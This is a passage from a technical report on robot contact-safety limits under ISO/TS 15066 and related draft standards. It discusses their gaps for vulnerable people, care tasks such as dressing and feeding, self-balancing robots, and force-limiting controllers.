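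$$3 \times 2 \times 0.87 = 5.22\ \text{hours}.$$

This leaves out pressure measurements and any changes to the robot's path or tool. Kirschner and colleagues estimate that even a minor adjustment to an installation can stop the machine for up to a working day. They argue that this downtime makes frequent changes uneconomical, although flexibility is a main reason for buying such robots.

Measurements also need to be repeated. DGUV calls for new ones after a conversion or a change of program, and warns that the loads can change when parts change or when joints and brakes wear. The American report has separate guidance on testing after modifications and repairs, and at regular intervals.

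Collision maps could shorten the search for a safe speed. Kirschner and colleagues suggest that engineers start from the speed the map indicates, so that they need only a few trials. Each robot still needs its own map, and a new tool or a different point of contact may invalidate it.

For a general-purpose robot, almost every step is in effect a change of program. Measuring one contact position and one body part for each of the four steps in the coat plan would take about three and a half hours, and the results might not apply to the next person, who would stand differently and wear a different coat.

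### How much speed the robot loses

Without a measurement, an engineer can choose cautious values for every unknown. Zanella and colleagues calculated how much this slows a Franka robot. Their baseline is the robot's speed when it can calculate its effective mass for each pose and direction, identify the body part it might hit, and rule out clamping. The table gives the remaining speed as a percentage of that baseline.

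| Body region | ISO's fixed mass, no clamping | Calculated mass, clamping possible | ISO's fixed mass, clamping possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 70% | 85% | 47% |
| Back and shoulders | 57% | 49% | 27% |
| Lower arms and wrists | 78% | 37% | 20% |
| Hands and fingers | 90% | 26% | 14% |

The permitted speed drops most for hands when clamping is possible. Clamping halves the hand's force limit and prevents the recoil that protects a light body part. The speed drops less for the face because its transient limit is no higher than its quasi-static one.

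The percentages are more reliable than some of the speeds used to calculate them. Zanella and colleagues start from 2.21 m/s for the hand, but with ISO's mass and stiffness values, their results imply a transient force of about 400 N instead of 280 N. This doesn't affect the percentages, since changing the force limit would scale every speed equally.

The starting point is optimistic, however, because it relies on the directional mass. When Kirschner and colleagues used that mass to set the speed of the same type of robot, the contact force exceeded the limit by 67 to 133 N. Some of the speed that Zanella and colleagues count as lost may therefore never have been safe.

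The allowed speed falls most when the engineer doesn't know which part of the body the robot might touch, because the limit for the face then has to apply everywhere. If the engineer also uses ISO's fixed mass and allows for possible clamping, the robot may move at 0.10 m/s, about 6% of the 1.77 m/s that Zanella and colleagues calculate for a free impact on the back.

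## Which people, injuries and robots do the limits leave out?

The limits in ISO/TS 15066 apply to healthy adults at work who touch a blunt part of an industrial robot. They don't account for children, frail older people or patients. Contact below the limits can still cut, burn or chafe the skin, or knock someone over. The collision formula behind the speed limits also assumes that the robot stays upright, which a walking robot does only while its motors and controller work.

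As of June 2026, ISO was revising its standard for service robots and drafting its first standard for industrial robots that must balance to stay upright, but had published neither.

### People outside the workplace

ISO 10218-2:2025, which absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, does not apply to several uses that involve vulnerable people, including medical uses, "healthcare of a person", "prosthetics and other aids for the physically impaired" and "lifting or transporting people" (ISO, 2025). It also excludes service robots and consumer products, because the public can have access to them. Underwater, military, police and space robots are excluded too.

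The standard separately lists hazards it doesn't cover even where it applies, including those arising "when the public or non-working adults have access". If a factory with an unfenced robot offers guided tours, the standard applies to the installation but doesn't cover the risk to visitors. Part 1, which deals with the robot itself, excludes access by "the public, all ages or non-working adults" (ISO, 2025).

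The exclusions match gaps in the data. DGUV reports that age played only a minor role in the Mainz pain study, but nobody in the study was over 66, so it can't show how an 85-year-old's skin or ribs respond to a squeeze.

The argument for limits based on pain depends on pain coming before injury, but old age or illness can reverse that order. Skin thins and bones lose mineral with age, so a load that only hurts a 30-year-old may tear an 85-year-old's skin or crack a rib. Measuring pain thresholds in people with nerve damage would make the limits worse, because numbness raises the threshold and the resulting limit would permit more force. Using a lower percentile of the Mainz data wouldn't solve the problem either, because it would protect the most pain-sensitive healthy adults, who don't necessarily have the weakest tissue. Limits for frail people would have to be based on the strength of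 their tissue.

A person in bed or in a wheelchair has a mattress or backrest behind much of their body, so many contacts that would only bump a standing worker would squeeze this person against it. If they can't move away or call out, the squeeze lasts until the robot or a carer ends it.

Children differ from adults in height as well as strength. Keeping large movements low over a table, as DGUV advises, helps protect an operator's head. But a four-year-old is about a metre tall, so an arm moving just above a 75 cm high table could hit the child in the face.

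ISO is also preparing a common set of safety requirements for industrial and service robots, ISO/WD 25874.2. Its abstract notes that service robots can be used with people of "any age or ability". The Mainz data can't supply contact limits for such a wide range of people. The data are particularly unsuitable for a robot that helps people put on their coats, because people who need this help are more likely than average to be frail or ill.

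### Injuries that a peak force or pressure misses

A blade needs little force to cut skin, and a pressure film can't measure the pressure under the blade's edge because it averages the load over each sensor cell. If an edge 0.01 mm wide presses across a cell 1 mm wide, the reading is about a hundredth of the true pressure.

ISO excludes sharp shapes instead of setting limits for them. Its draft report on contact limits for machinery, ISO/DTR 21260 (ISO, 2025), requires edges to have a radius of at least 0.3 mm and corners a radius of at least 4 mm. A manufacturer can design a robot's surface to meet this rule, but the robot no longer meets it when it picks up scissors.

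Burns depend mainly on the temperature of the surface and the duration of contact. A hot pan resting lightly on a forearm can burn the skin while staying within both the force and pressure limits. The draft leaves hot and cold surfaces to the ISO 13732 series of standards.

Friction can injure skin by dragging it sideways. If $p$ is the pressure and $f$ the coefficient of friction, the shear stress in a sliding contact is

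$$\tau = f\,p.$$

The draft limits shear stress to 5 N/cm² for a single slide. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a contact reaches this limit at a pressure of 10 N/cm². The quasi-static pressure limit for the back of the non-dominant hand is 190 N/cm². At that pressure, the same friction would produce a shear stress 19 times the draft limit. A sleeve normally presses far more lightly than that, but it might catch on a thumb while the robot keeps pulling.

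The quasi-static limits also specify no maximum duration, although the Mainz probe pressed for only seconds. A patient who can't turn over may develop pressure sores within hours, even though the pressure under a person lying on a mattress averages well under 1 N/cm². If a robot's brakes lock in a power failure while it is clamping an arm, the arm may stay trapped until someone frees it. Repeated contact is also a concern, because the bruises in the Mainz study appeared only after repeated presses on the same spot.

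In other accidents, something other than the robot causes the injury. Someone who loses their balance may hit the floor much harder than a robot within the limits would hit them. A head that drops freely from 1.5 m lands at about 5.4 m/s. An earlier draft of the machinery document (ISO, 2018) covered falls caused by a machine's movement, but the 2025 draft excludes anything that happens after the initial contact, such as a fall or a heart attack.

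The collision formula can give a lower force for a push that is more likely to knock someone over. Suppose a UR10e hits the thigh of a standing adult at 1 m/s. With an effective mass of 10.87 kg for the robot and 75 kg for the adult, both are moving at 0.13 m/s when the force is greatest. If the robot hits a 15 kg child instead, the shared speed is 0.42 m/s. If the tissue is equally stiff, the force on the child is about 19% lower, although the child is set moving more than three times as fast as the adult.

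Contact tests also don't measure the danger of a dropped load. If a gripper drops a 5 kg box from a height of 1 m, the box lands with about 49 joules of energy. That is more than 90 times the 0.52 joules that a hand absorbs at its transient force limit, according to ISO's model. The box may well land on a foot, and the table has no limit for feet.

### Pain, energy and the ISO 21260 draft

Zanella and colleagues ask whether safety should mean only preventing injury or also avoiding pain and discomfort. They recommend measuring energy because they consider it directly linked to potential harm and because a robot can monitor and adjust its energy as it moves. Energy also doesn't depend on people reporting pain, so researchers can relate it to tissue damage in tests without volunteers.

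Energy density is the energy of an impact divided by the contact area. The ISO 21260 draft uses it alongside force and pressure, and sorts contacts into five groups by type and frequency.

| Group | Type of contact | Condition | Force limit (N) | Pressure limit (N/cm²) | Other limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | brief impact | below the pain limit, at any frequency | 44 | 56 | 0.18 J/cm² |
| G2 | brief impact | at most once a day for the same person | 120 | 150 | 1.0 J/cm² |
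| G3 | sustained contact | below the pain limit, at any frequency | 22 | 28 | none |
| G4 | sustained contact | at most once a day for the same person | 43 | 54 | none |
| G5 | sliding contact | up to one slide per second | none | none | shear stress of 5 N/cm² for one slide, 2.5 N/cm² for rubbing longer than 30 minutes |

The draft improves on ISO/TS 15066 by taking the frequency of contact into account. A bump that a worker can tolerate once a day may be unacceptable if it happens every minute. The draft states that G2 contacts carry a higher risk of slight injuries, such as minor bruises.

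The draft's limits are also much lower. ISO/TS 15066 allows squeezing forces of 110 to 220 N and pressures of 120 to 300 N/cm² from the shoulders down. Even the G4 limits, which allow contact only once a day, are less than half the lowest of these values. For brief impacts, ISO/TS 15066 allows 220 to 440 N, compared with 120 N in G2. Different ISO committees wrote the two documents, one for machinery safety and one for robotics.

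The Mainz results make the painless limits look plausible. At the pad of the non-dominant forefinger, a tenth of the participants reported pain at or below 35 N, and the G3 limit is lower, at 22 N. However, the draft's force limits may not be based on separate measurements. In all four groups that have a force limit, it is within 1 N of the pressure limit multiplied by the draft's minimum contact area of 0.8 cm². The draft therefore seems to offer little new evidence about how hard a broad, padded surface may push.

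The draft also uses the same limits for every body region up to the shoulders. For energy, this is a serious simplification, because the same energy produces a higher peak force in stiffer tissue. Over the minimum area, the G2 energy limit allows 0.8 J. The draft pairs this with a force of 120 N. If the tissue behaves like a linear spring, that implies a stiffness of 9 N/mm, which is close to the ISO/TS 15066 value for the abdomen. The ISO/TS 15066 value for the hand is 75 N/mm, so the same energy would produce about 346 N there. That impact would exceed the draft's force limit, but a robot that monitored only its energy density could still cause it.

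ISO has not yet published the draft. ISO planned it as an international standard in 2018, and the European standards body CEN has since abandoned its adoption of the 2018 draft. By 2025 ISO had turned the project into a technical report, which would rank below ISO/TS 15066. The vote closed on 18 September 2025, and Certifico's *ISO/TR 21260* (2025) listed the report as under publication a day later, but ISO then referred it back to the committee.

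### Robots that can fall on someone

An emergency stop on a fixed arm can leave a hand trapped, but the arm doesn't topple because its base is bolted to the floor. A two-legged robot that loses power may collapse. ISO uses the term "actively controlled stability" for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The category also includes four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels.

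The collision formula doesn't account for such a fall, because it includes only the energy of the robot's motion just before contact. A robot standing still has none, so the formula implies it is harmless, even though a fall would release its gravitational energy.

Suppose a robot weighing 60 kg and standing 1.7 m tall topples like a uniform pole. Its centre of mass drops 0.85 m, releasing

$$E = mgh = 60 \times 9.81 \times 0.85 \approx 500\ \text{J}.$$

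The top of the robot reaches the floor at about 7 m/s. If the back of a person lying there absorbed all the energy of the fall, ISO's stiffness of 35 N/mm for the back would give a force of about 5,900 N, compared with the transient limit of 420 N. This is only a rough indication of scale, because tissue doesn't behave like a linear spring under such a load and the floor would take part of the impact in a real fall. The robot might catch itself with a step or lower itself by bending its knees, but only if its motors and controller still work.

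A walking robot departs from the model in other ways even when it doesn't fall. ISO's formula gives an empty-handed 60 kg robot an effective mass of 30 kg, whether it brushes someone with a finger or leans on them with its whole body.

The designer of a fixed installation can also measure the gap between the arm and the nearest table, and keep the arm away from people's heads. But a walking robot can trap someone against any wall or doorframe it passes, and if it is as tall as a person, its hands will often move at head height.

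### The standards in preparation

The proposal for ISO 25785-1, on BSI's website, explains why ISO needed a new standard for self-balancing robots. ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots with actively controlled stability, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, doesn't address industrial environments. A separate ISO working draft on industrial mobile robots also excludes self-balancing robots.

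ISO 25785-1 was still a working draft in June 2025, according to ISO's project record. A year later, it was a committee draft under consultation. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* records that work on a European version began in January 2026. Part 1 covers only the robot, and a separate Part 2 will cover integrating it into an application.

ISO 25785-1, which ISO has not yet published, will apply only in workplaces where the public has restricted access or none. It excludes homes and medical settings. For self-balancing robots used outside industry, ISO's scope statement refers to other standards, such as ISO 13482.

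The current edition of ISO 13482 dates from 2014. Its replacement will cover service robots in personal and commercial use, but not medical applications. In June 2026, the replacement was still at stage 50.00, when ISO registers the final draft for a formal vote.

The 2024 draft covers much more than contact force. Its contents page lists clauses on autonomous decisions and actions, and on hazards from the robot's shape, extreme temperatures, power failure, and instability during travel, while carrying loads and after a collision. The draft also treats collisions separately from physical contact during interaction, which matters when a robot's job includes touching people. None of the annex titles refers to a table of contact limits, although the clauses may contain limits.

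| Document | What it covers | Where it applies | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-2:2025 | industrial robot applications | workplaces; hazards from public access not covered | published |
| ISO 13482 | service robots | personal and commercial use | 2014 edition published, final draft of the revision awaiting approval |
| ISO 25785-1 | self-balancing mobile robots | workplaces with no or restricted public access | committee draft |
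| ISO/TR 21260 | contact between adults and machines of every kind, up to the shoulders | wherever machines touch people | draft returned to the committee |

### The Figure AI lawsuit

A lawsuit over humanoid robots makes the lack of a finished standard more pressing. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reported that Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, sued it in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, claiming that it dismissed him for raising safety concerns.

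According to the complaint, Gruendel tested the impact force of one of the company's robots in July 2025. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes his allegation that the force was "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". He also calculated that it was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. He alleges that in a separate incident, a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator beside an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door.

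The complaint also alleges that the company had no formal risk assessment when Gruendel arrived, and that it later removed a safety feature because someone disliked how it looked. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary of the case, dates his dismissal to 2 September 2025, a few days after his most detailed written warnings.

Figure AI denies the claims. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Thubron reported in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel is seeking damages and a jury trial. No court had ruled on the allegations when these reports appeared in November and December 2025.

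The comparison with pain is hard to convert into newtons because pain thresholds vary so much across the body. If it referred to ISO's limits, twenty times the 65 N limit for the face would be 1,300 N, and twenty times the transient limit for the hand would be 5,600 N. Either force would clearly fail a contact test under ISO/TS 15066. If the allegation is true, such a test would have revealed this danger, but ISO had no published safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots that could have required it.

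## What if pressing on a person is the task?

When a factory robot touches someone, something has usually gone wrong, and the limits in ISO/TS 15066 keep such contact tolerable. But a robot that pulls a sleeve over a person's arm has to touch them to do its job. The contact may last a minute or more, and the person expects it.

Researchers who build robots for dressing, washing and feeding choose their own force caps, typically between 3 and 35 N. All of these are less than a quarter of ISO's force limit for the same body part. In one dressing study, participants pressed the emergency stop at forces well below ISO's limit. But lifting a person can exceed the limits without hurting anyone.

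### Does the specification cover intentional contact?

Not all accounts of ISO/TS 15066 mention intentional contact. *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, a trade association's summary, mentions only "incidental contact", which must not cause pain or injury. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) describes power and force limiting as covering "intentional or incidental contact". In the 2016 slides *Collaborative Robot Technical Specification ISO/TS 15066 Update*, Nelson Shea also says that contact can be intentional or unintentional, and that a risk assessment has to consider both intended and reasonably foreseeable contact.

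According to the same slides, designers should make contact "infrequent and avoidable" and prevent any contact with the head, throat and neck. DGUV also wants contact kept to a minimum. Most plausibly, the specification permits deliberate contact, such as a worker pushing the arm aside, under the same limits, but on the assumption that less contact is better. A dressing robot can't follow that advice because its task requires frequent contact, and a feeding robot can't avoid contact with the head.

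Nelson Shea also asks when repeated contact that is painless at first becomes painful and unacceptable. The table of limits doesn't specify when this happens, even though a washcloth may pass over the same skin dozens of times.

The specification covers only industrial robots, so care tasks can be compared against its limits but do not have to meet them. ISO says only that the specification's safety principles "can be useful to other areas of robotics".

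ISO's draft report on contact limits for machinery comes closer to covering these tasks. ISO says the report covers both intentional and unintentional contact, and its contents page lists a clause called "Contact to lift or move a person". But in the draft, ISO tells designers to prevent contact above the shoulders, which would rule out feeding someone, washing their face or pulling a jumper over their head.

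### Forces in robot-assisted dressing

*Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which a robot pulled a long, narrow sleeve over one arm of each of 12 adults, aged 21 to 39, while they waved, scratched their head or used a phone. In all 264 trials, including those of two older systems tested for comparison, the robot stopped if the force exceeded 18 N or the participant asked it to stop. The researchers based this cap on an earlier dressing study, not on ISO's limits.

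Most forces were much lower. In a preliminary study with eight people, 95% of the recorded forces were no more than 8 N. The researchers used this figure to train the robot to be gentle, by adding a penalty for force to its training score:

$$r_{\text{force}} = -\min\left(1, \frac{f}{8}\right)^2,$$

where $f$ is the force in newtons. A pull of 4 N incurs a quarter of the maximum penalty, and any pull of 8 N or more incurs all of it. Participants agreed on average that the new system's force was appropriate.

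Some of the force came from the participants' own movements. Some who lowered their arm during a trial dragged the garment and the gripper down with them. In one failed trial, the sleeve caught beneath the elbow.

In *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025), an occupational therapist pulled a sleeve over the left arms of seven healthy people, who held postures common after a stroke. The researchers measured the force in 28 trials and used what the participants found comfortable to set thresholds for a dressing robot. Forces up to 15 N counted as normal, 15 to 35 N as a possible snag, and above 35 N as hazardous.

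They then tested the robot on two healthy members of the research group and snagged the sleeve on purpose. The robot paused above 35 N and either asked the participant for help or tried to free the sleeve itself. Participants cleared 25 of 31 severe snags by hand and had the robot abandon the task in the other six. The robot cleared 20 of 23 on its own.

In three further trials, the researchers switched these safeguards off. The force rose to between 40 and 60 N, and each trial ended with the participant pressing the emergency stop. Since ISO's force limit for the upper arm is 150 N, a robot that relied on this limit alone would have kept pulling. Trials with two healthy colleagues can't establish a safe threshold for stroke patients, but they show that people may want a robot to stop well below the limit.

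### Forces in washing and feeding

Washing a person takes little force. In *Multidimensional Capacitive Sensing for Robot-Assisted Dressing and Bathing* (2019), a robot wiped participants' arms and legs with a wet cloth. It applied less than 6 N on average, and the researchers set a force threshold of 20 N.

*High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (2026) reports that when clinicians wiped gently in demonstrations, the signal was in several cases below 0.04 N, the least that the tactile sensors could detect. Holding the body steady took substantially more force than wiping, so a robot that monitors only for high forces would detect the hold more readily. The hold also restrains the person, so they may have strong feelings about it at any force.

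Feeding robots have the lowest force cap. In *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022), a robot placed food in the mouths of 11 able-bodied adults and stopped automatically if the force exceeded 3 N. ISO/TS 15066 has no limit for the inside of the mouth, so the closest comparison is its limit for the face.

The table below compares these forces with ISO's quasi-static force limits. It uses the lowest applicable limit when a task involves more than one body region.

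| Task | Force (N) | ISO's limit (N) | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressing an arm, 95th percentile of recorded forces (Hao and colleagues) | 8 | 150 | 5% |
| Dressing an arm, robot stops (Hao and colleagues) | 18 | 150 | 12% |
| Dressing an arm, robot pauses (Rafiq and colleagues) | 35 | 150 | 23% |
| Dressing an arm, highest force without safeguards (Rafiq and colleagues) | 60 | 150 | 40% |
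| Washing an arm or leg, average (*Multidimensional Capacitive Sensing for Robot-Assisted Dressing and Bathing*) | under 6 | 130 | under 5% |
| Washing an arm or leg, force threshold (*Multidimensional Capacitive Sensing for Robot-Assisted Dressing and Bathing*) | 20 | 130 | 15% |
| Feeding, robot stops (*In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing*) | 3 | 65 (face) | 5% |

This comparison leaves out pressure because the robots in the dressing studies measured only the force on their own arms. A tight cuff, for example, squeezes the wrist from all sides, but the pushes from opposite sides cancel, so the robot's sensors may register almost nothing.

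### Harmless contact above the limit

A robot can exceed the force limits even when it lifts someone well. A 70 kg adult weighs about 687 N. If the robot carries them with one support under the back and another under the thighs, and each takes half the weight, each support pushes with about 343 N, which is above the limits of 210 N for the back and 220 N for the thighs.

The pressure can still be very low. If the support under the back is padded and has a contact area of 400 cm², the average pressure is

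$$p = \frac{343\ \text{N}}{400\ \text{cm}^2} \approx 0.9\ \text{N/cm}^2,$$

less than 1% of the lowest pressure limit for the back. A chair pushes on a seated person with a similar force.

The force limit is a poor guide for lifting a person because it is meant for contact that squeezes the body between two surfaces. In a lift, the upward push balances the person's weight, which is spread through the body.

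Even lifting one leg would exceed the force limit in the draft for machinery. A leg makes up about 16% of body weight, or 110 N for the same adult, while the draft allows sustained contact of at most 43 N, and only once a day. This may be why the draft has a separate clause on lifting. ISO also includes an annex with the weights of body segments.

A firm massage can exceed the limit too. A 70 kg masseur who leans a third of their weight on a client's back presses with about 230 N, 20 N above the limit. A healthy client may find this pleasant, or may want it to hurt a little. According to Nelson Shea's slides, collaborative operation is allowed only up to the onset of pain, so even a massage the client asked for could be ruled out. The same push could break a rib in someone with osteoporosis, so the client's wishes can't be the only criterion.

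### Small forces that can still do harm

A painful shoulder shows how much can go wrong below the limit. The table limits the load on the tissue that the robot touches, but a pull on the wrist also turns the arm at the shoulder. The turning effect, or torque, is the force multiplied by its distance from the joint:

$$\tau = F \cdot d.$$

The arm of a 70 kg adult weighs about 34 N, and its centre of mass is roughly halfway between the shoulder and the wrist. About 18 N at the wrist is therefore enough to hold a relaxed arm out horizontally, which happens to be the cap that Hao and colleagues chose. If the wrist is 55 cm from the shoulder, this force produces a torque of about 10 newton-metres at the shoulder. ISO's forearm limit of 160 N, applied at the same point, would produce 88 newton-metres.

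In the coat plan, the man can't raise his shoulder. If his sleeve catches and the robot keeps pulling upward, it could push the joint past its comfortable range with about a ninth of the permitted force. Neither the force limit nor the pressure limit accounts for the joint.

When a robot feeds someone with a spoon, the spoon's position and timing can matter more than its force. A light touch at the back of the tongue can make a person gag, and food that arrives while they are breathing in or coughing can enter the airway. A robot could cause either without coming near the 65 N limit for the face.

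Researchers disagree about how well contact force indicates comfort during feeding. *Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2025) treats comfort as a matter of keeping contact forces low. Its simulations record the peak force and also the sum of the forces over the whole contact, because even a low force can become uncomfortable if it lasts. A spoon pressing with 1 N for five seconds has a third of the peak force of one pressing with 3 N for half a second, but more than three times the total.

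*Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (2021) tested feeding with real people and found applied force uninformative. Every bite jolts the fork, often with noticeably more force than the small contacts that make feeding uncomfortable, so a force limit low enough to catch an unpleasant poke may also stop the robot during a normal bite. This objection is persuasive because it comes from tests with people eating, whereas the simulation assumes the link between force and comfort.

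### Consent, pain and the power to stop

The person being touched knows things that a force sensor can't measure, such as whether they have agreed to the contact. Wiping someone's thigh with a force of 5 N, about 2% of the limit, is help if they have agreed to a wash but a violation if they have refused.

In these studies, participants consented before the session began. Hao and colleagues read their participants a script explaining that the gripper might occasionally touch them and that they could stop a trial or ask for a break. The robot in *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* also paused before it moved toward the participant, but a supervising researcher confirmed that it could continue.

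Some researchers asked about comfort before choosing the force. In *RABBIT* (2024), researchers first demonstrated a washing robot to each participant, including someone with limited mobility, so they could adjust the force to that person's feedback. In *SkinGrip* (2024), a robot closed soft fingers around an arm or leg, and the researchers set its contact thresholds at the point where participants said the grip was comfortable and made full contact. These settings account for differences between people, which a single number for everyone can't, but a setting that is comfortable at the start may become uncomfortable later.

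Rafiq and colleagues let people report pain through a chatbot while a robot dressed them. When someone reported pain, the robot paused and offered to continue more gently or to stop. If the person chose to continue, the robot slowed down. If they asked it to slow down further when it was already at its minimum speed, it abandoned the task. In three trials with staged reports of pain, the robot finished dressing the participant once and abandoned the task twice.

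In the trial described in detail, the force had peaked at only about 5 N before the participant reported pain. The robot's force monitor would have treated that force as normal. The trial shows that the system could respond to a problem its force threshold would miss, but it doesn't show that 5 N hurts, because the report of pain was staged.

The robot responded by slowing down while the force stayed roughly stable, which may not help if the pain comes from the position of the arm. Participants also had to type their messages, which requires a free hand. The researchers plan to add voice commands.

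The people who most need help with dressing or eating may find it hardest to signal that something is wrong. An emergency stop button is useless to someone who can't move their hands. Someone with a spinal cord injury may also have no feeling in the limb the robot is pulling, and so be unable to report pain there. These people still need a force cap, even though it misses so much.

*WAFFLE* (2025) describes an alternative for feeding, in which wearable sensors are used to predict when a person is ready for a bite and the robot moves forward or stops accordingly. Two of the participants were a man with a spinal cord injury who had limited head and neck movement, and a woman with multiple sclerosis. Both had used a feeding robot before and signalled to it through a web page. The man had also signalled by nodding.

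A robot can misinterpret a person's body signals. In an earlier part of the study, people accidentally stopped the robot by opening their mouths as the food approached. The researchers changed the system so that the robot always completes its movement once it is within 5 cm of the mouth. This makes sense if the fork stops in front of the lips, but with a robot that puts food inside the mouth, the same rule would disable this way of stopping it just when the person might need it most.

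Stopping can also create a new problem. A factory robot that has bumped into someone can usually stop and back away. If a dressing robot stops halfway, the person may be left with an arm stuck in a sleeve, which is why the chatbot tells the user in its final message that it will call for assistance. A robot holding someone above a bed can't let go when that person says "stop". It has to hold them steady or lower them, and either way it keeps pressing on them.

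## Can a general-purpose robot predict and limit its contact force?

A general-purpose robot can estimate its contact force before a step and reduce it during the step, but neither ability is reliable enough yet to replace a measurement. Several controllers enforce the limits in ISO/TS 15066 while the robot moves, though much of the evidence for them comes from simulations. Learned models have begun to use force readings, which makes them better at handling objects. In simulated tests, however, models that completed more than 90% of their tasks still broke a safety rule in about a fifth to a quarter of attempts. Machine safety standards call for a separate, far more dependable function to enforce a limit.

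### What the robot has to estimate before each step

An integrator can measure a fixed installation once, because its tools, loads and paths are known. For a general-purpose robot, five things may change from one step to the next:

- The payload affects ISO's estimate of the robot's mass, in which an error of a kilogram counts twice as much as the same error in the arm's own mass. The robot can weigh a coat by lifting it, but once the sleeve is on someone's forearm, it is lifting part of the person too.
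- The effective mass changes with the arm's pose and the direction of contact, and calculating it takes an accurate model of the arm's inertia.
- The contact shape depends on what the robot is holding and which side of it meets the person. A camera may not see an edge on the far side.
- The body region within reach depends on where the person moves next.
- The risk of clamping depends on what is behind the body part, which the person may be hiding from the camera.

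Predicting the body region is difficult even in a workplace that never changes. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, placed a simulated worker in models of six industrial workplaces, each with a deliberate safety flaw. They used a guided search to look for movements that would lead to a contact above the limit for the body region hit. The worker could combine walking and upper-body movements in 36 ways, which allowed about 2.8 trillion sequences of eight movements, each sequence lasting only 1.6 seconds. The search also checked where the worker's arms could reach, including around barriers. In 60 runs, the guided search missed the flaw once and a random search missed it seven times.

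A person still has to judge whether each simulated contact is realistic, because the simulation is simplified and deliberately cautious. An integrator can do this while planning a workplace, but a general-purpose robot would need that judgment before every step, in a room nobody has modelled.

The answer can also go out of date quickly. The simulated worker walks at 1.6 m/s, the approach speed assumed in ISO 13855, and so covers about half a metre in a third of a second. Some learned models take roughly that long between one set of commands and the next.

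### Making the arm behave as if it were lighter

An ordinary position controller keeps pushing when something blocks the arm. Impedance control makes the arm behave as though a spring and a damper connected it to its target, so it gives way. If the spring has a stiffness of 500 N/m and an obstacle holds the arm 10 cm short of its target, the arm presses with 50 N, and halving the stiffness would halve that force.

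Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066*, combine this method with ISO's speed limit. Their controller makes the arm follow the equation

$$M_d\ddot{e} + K_d\dot{e} + K_p e = F_{\text{ext}},$$

where $e$ is the arm's deviation from its target and $F_{\text{ext}}$ is the measured contact force. The designer chooses the apparent mass $M_d$, the damping $K_d$ and the stiffness $K_p$. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi choose $M_d$ so that the effective mass in the direction of motion falls to a fraction $\lambda$ of its real value:

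$$m_R' = \lambda\, m_R.$$

ISO's formula allows a lighter robot to move faster. If the robot's effective mass is multiplied by $\lambda$, the permitted speed against a body part that can't recoil is multiplied by $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so halving the mass raises the permitted speed by 41%.

A simulated three-jointed arm moving near a person's abdomen finished its task in 2.84 seconds with $\lambda = 0.5$ and in 3.86 seconds with a standard controller that applied the same formula using the arm's real effective mass. For a simulated Franka arm near a person's face, setting $\lambda$ to 0.6 reduced the time from 7.48 to 6.70 seconds.

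The extra speed is safe only if the motors offset part of the arm's mass during an impact. The method assumes error-free force measurements, and neither simulation includes a collision. If the motors respond too late, the arm hits the person with its full mass at the higher speed. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a trapped body part, ISO's formula gives a force 41% above the limit. The Franka tests by Kirschner and colleagues showed that setting the speed from too low a mass can push the force above the limit. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi leave tests on a physical robot and an analysis of the controller's stability to future work.

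### Capping the energy of a collision

Benzi and colleagues limit the robot's energy directly. They start from the energy that a body region may absorb, which follows from its force limit and its stiffness $k$:

$$E_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k}.$$

Their controller uses an energy tank, which is an account kept in software rather than a physical part. The account $T$ records how much energy the motors may still spend on motion. Speeding up draws on it and slowing down pays energy back, so the account and the robot's kinetic energy $H$ always add up to the same total. As long as the controller keeps the account above a floor $\varepsilon$,

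$$H(t) \le H(0) + T(0) - \varepsilon.$$

The designer sets the initial energy budget so that the right-hand side equals $E_{\max}$. If the next push would use more energy than remains in the budget, the controller scales it down, to zero if necessary. This doesn't require a model of the arm's inertia, which is useful for a robot whose load keeps changing.

The robot still has to identify the nearest body region, and a mistake can be serious. The table below applies the energy formula to four regions, using the transient force limit for each except the face, which has no transient limit. The last column gives the speed at which a UR10e with an effective mass of 10.87 kg has the calculated energy.

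| Body region | Force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Permitted energy (J) | Speed of a UR10e (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 75 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Hands and fingers | 280 | 75 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Chest | 280 | 25 | 1.57 | 0.54 |
| Back and shoulders | 420 | 35 | 2.52 | 0.68 |

A robot straightening a collar might be a few centimetres from both the shoulder and the face. If it used the limit for the shoulder and hit the face, it could carry about 90 times the energy permitted for the face.

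The energy cap makes it less important for the robot to estimate correctly whether a hand is trapped, because the cap covers all of the robot's kinetic energy, including the part that a recoiling hand would not absorb. Near a hand, a UR10e would have to stay at or below 0.31 m/s in either case.

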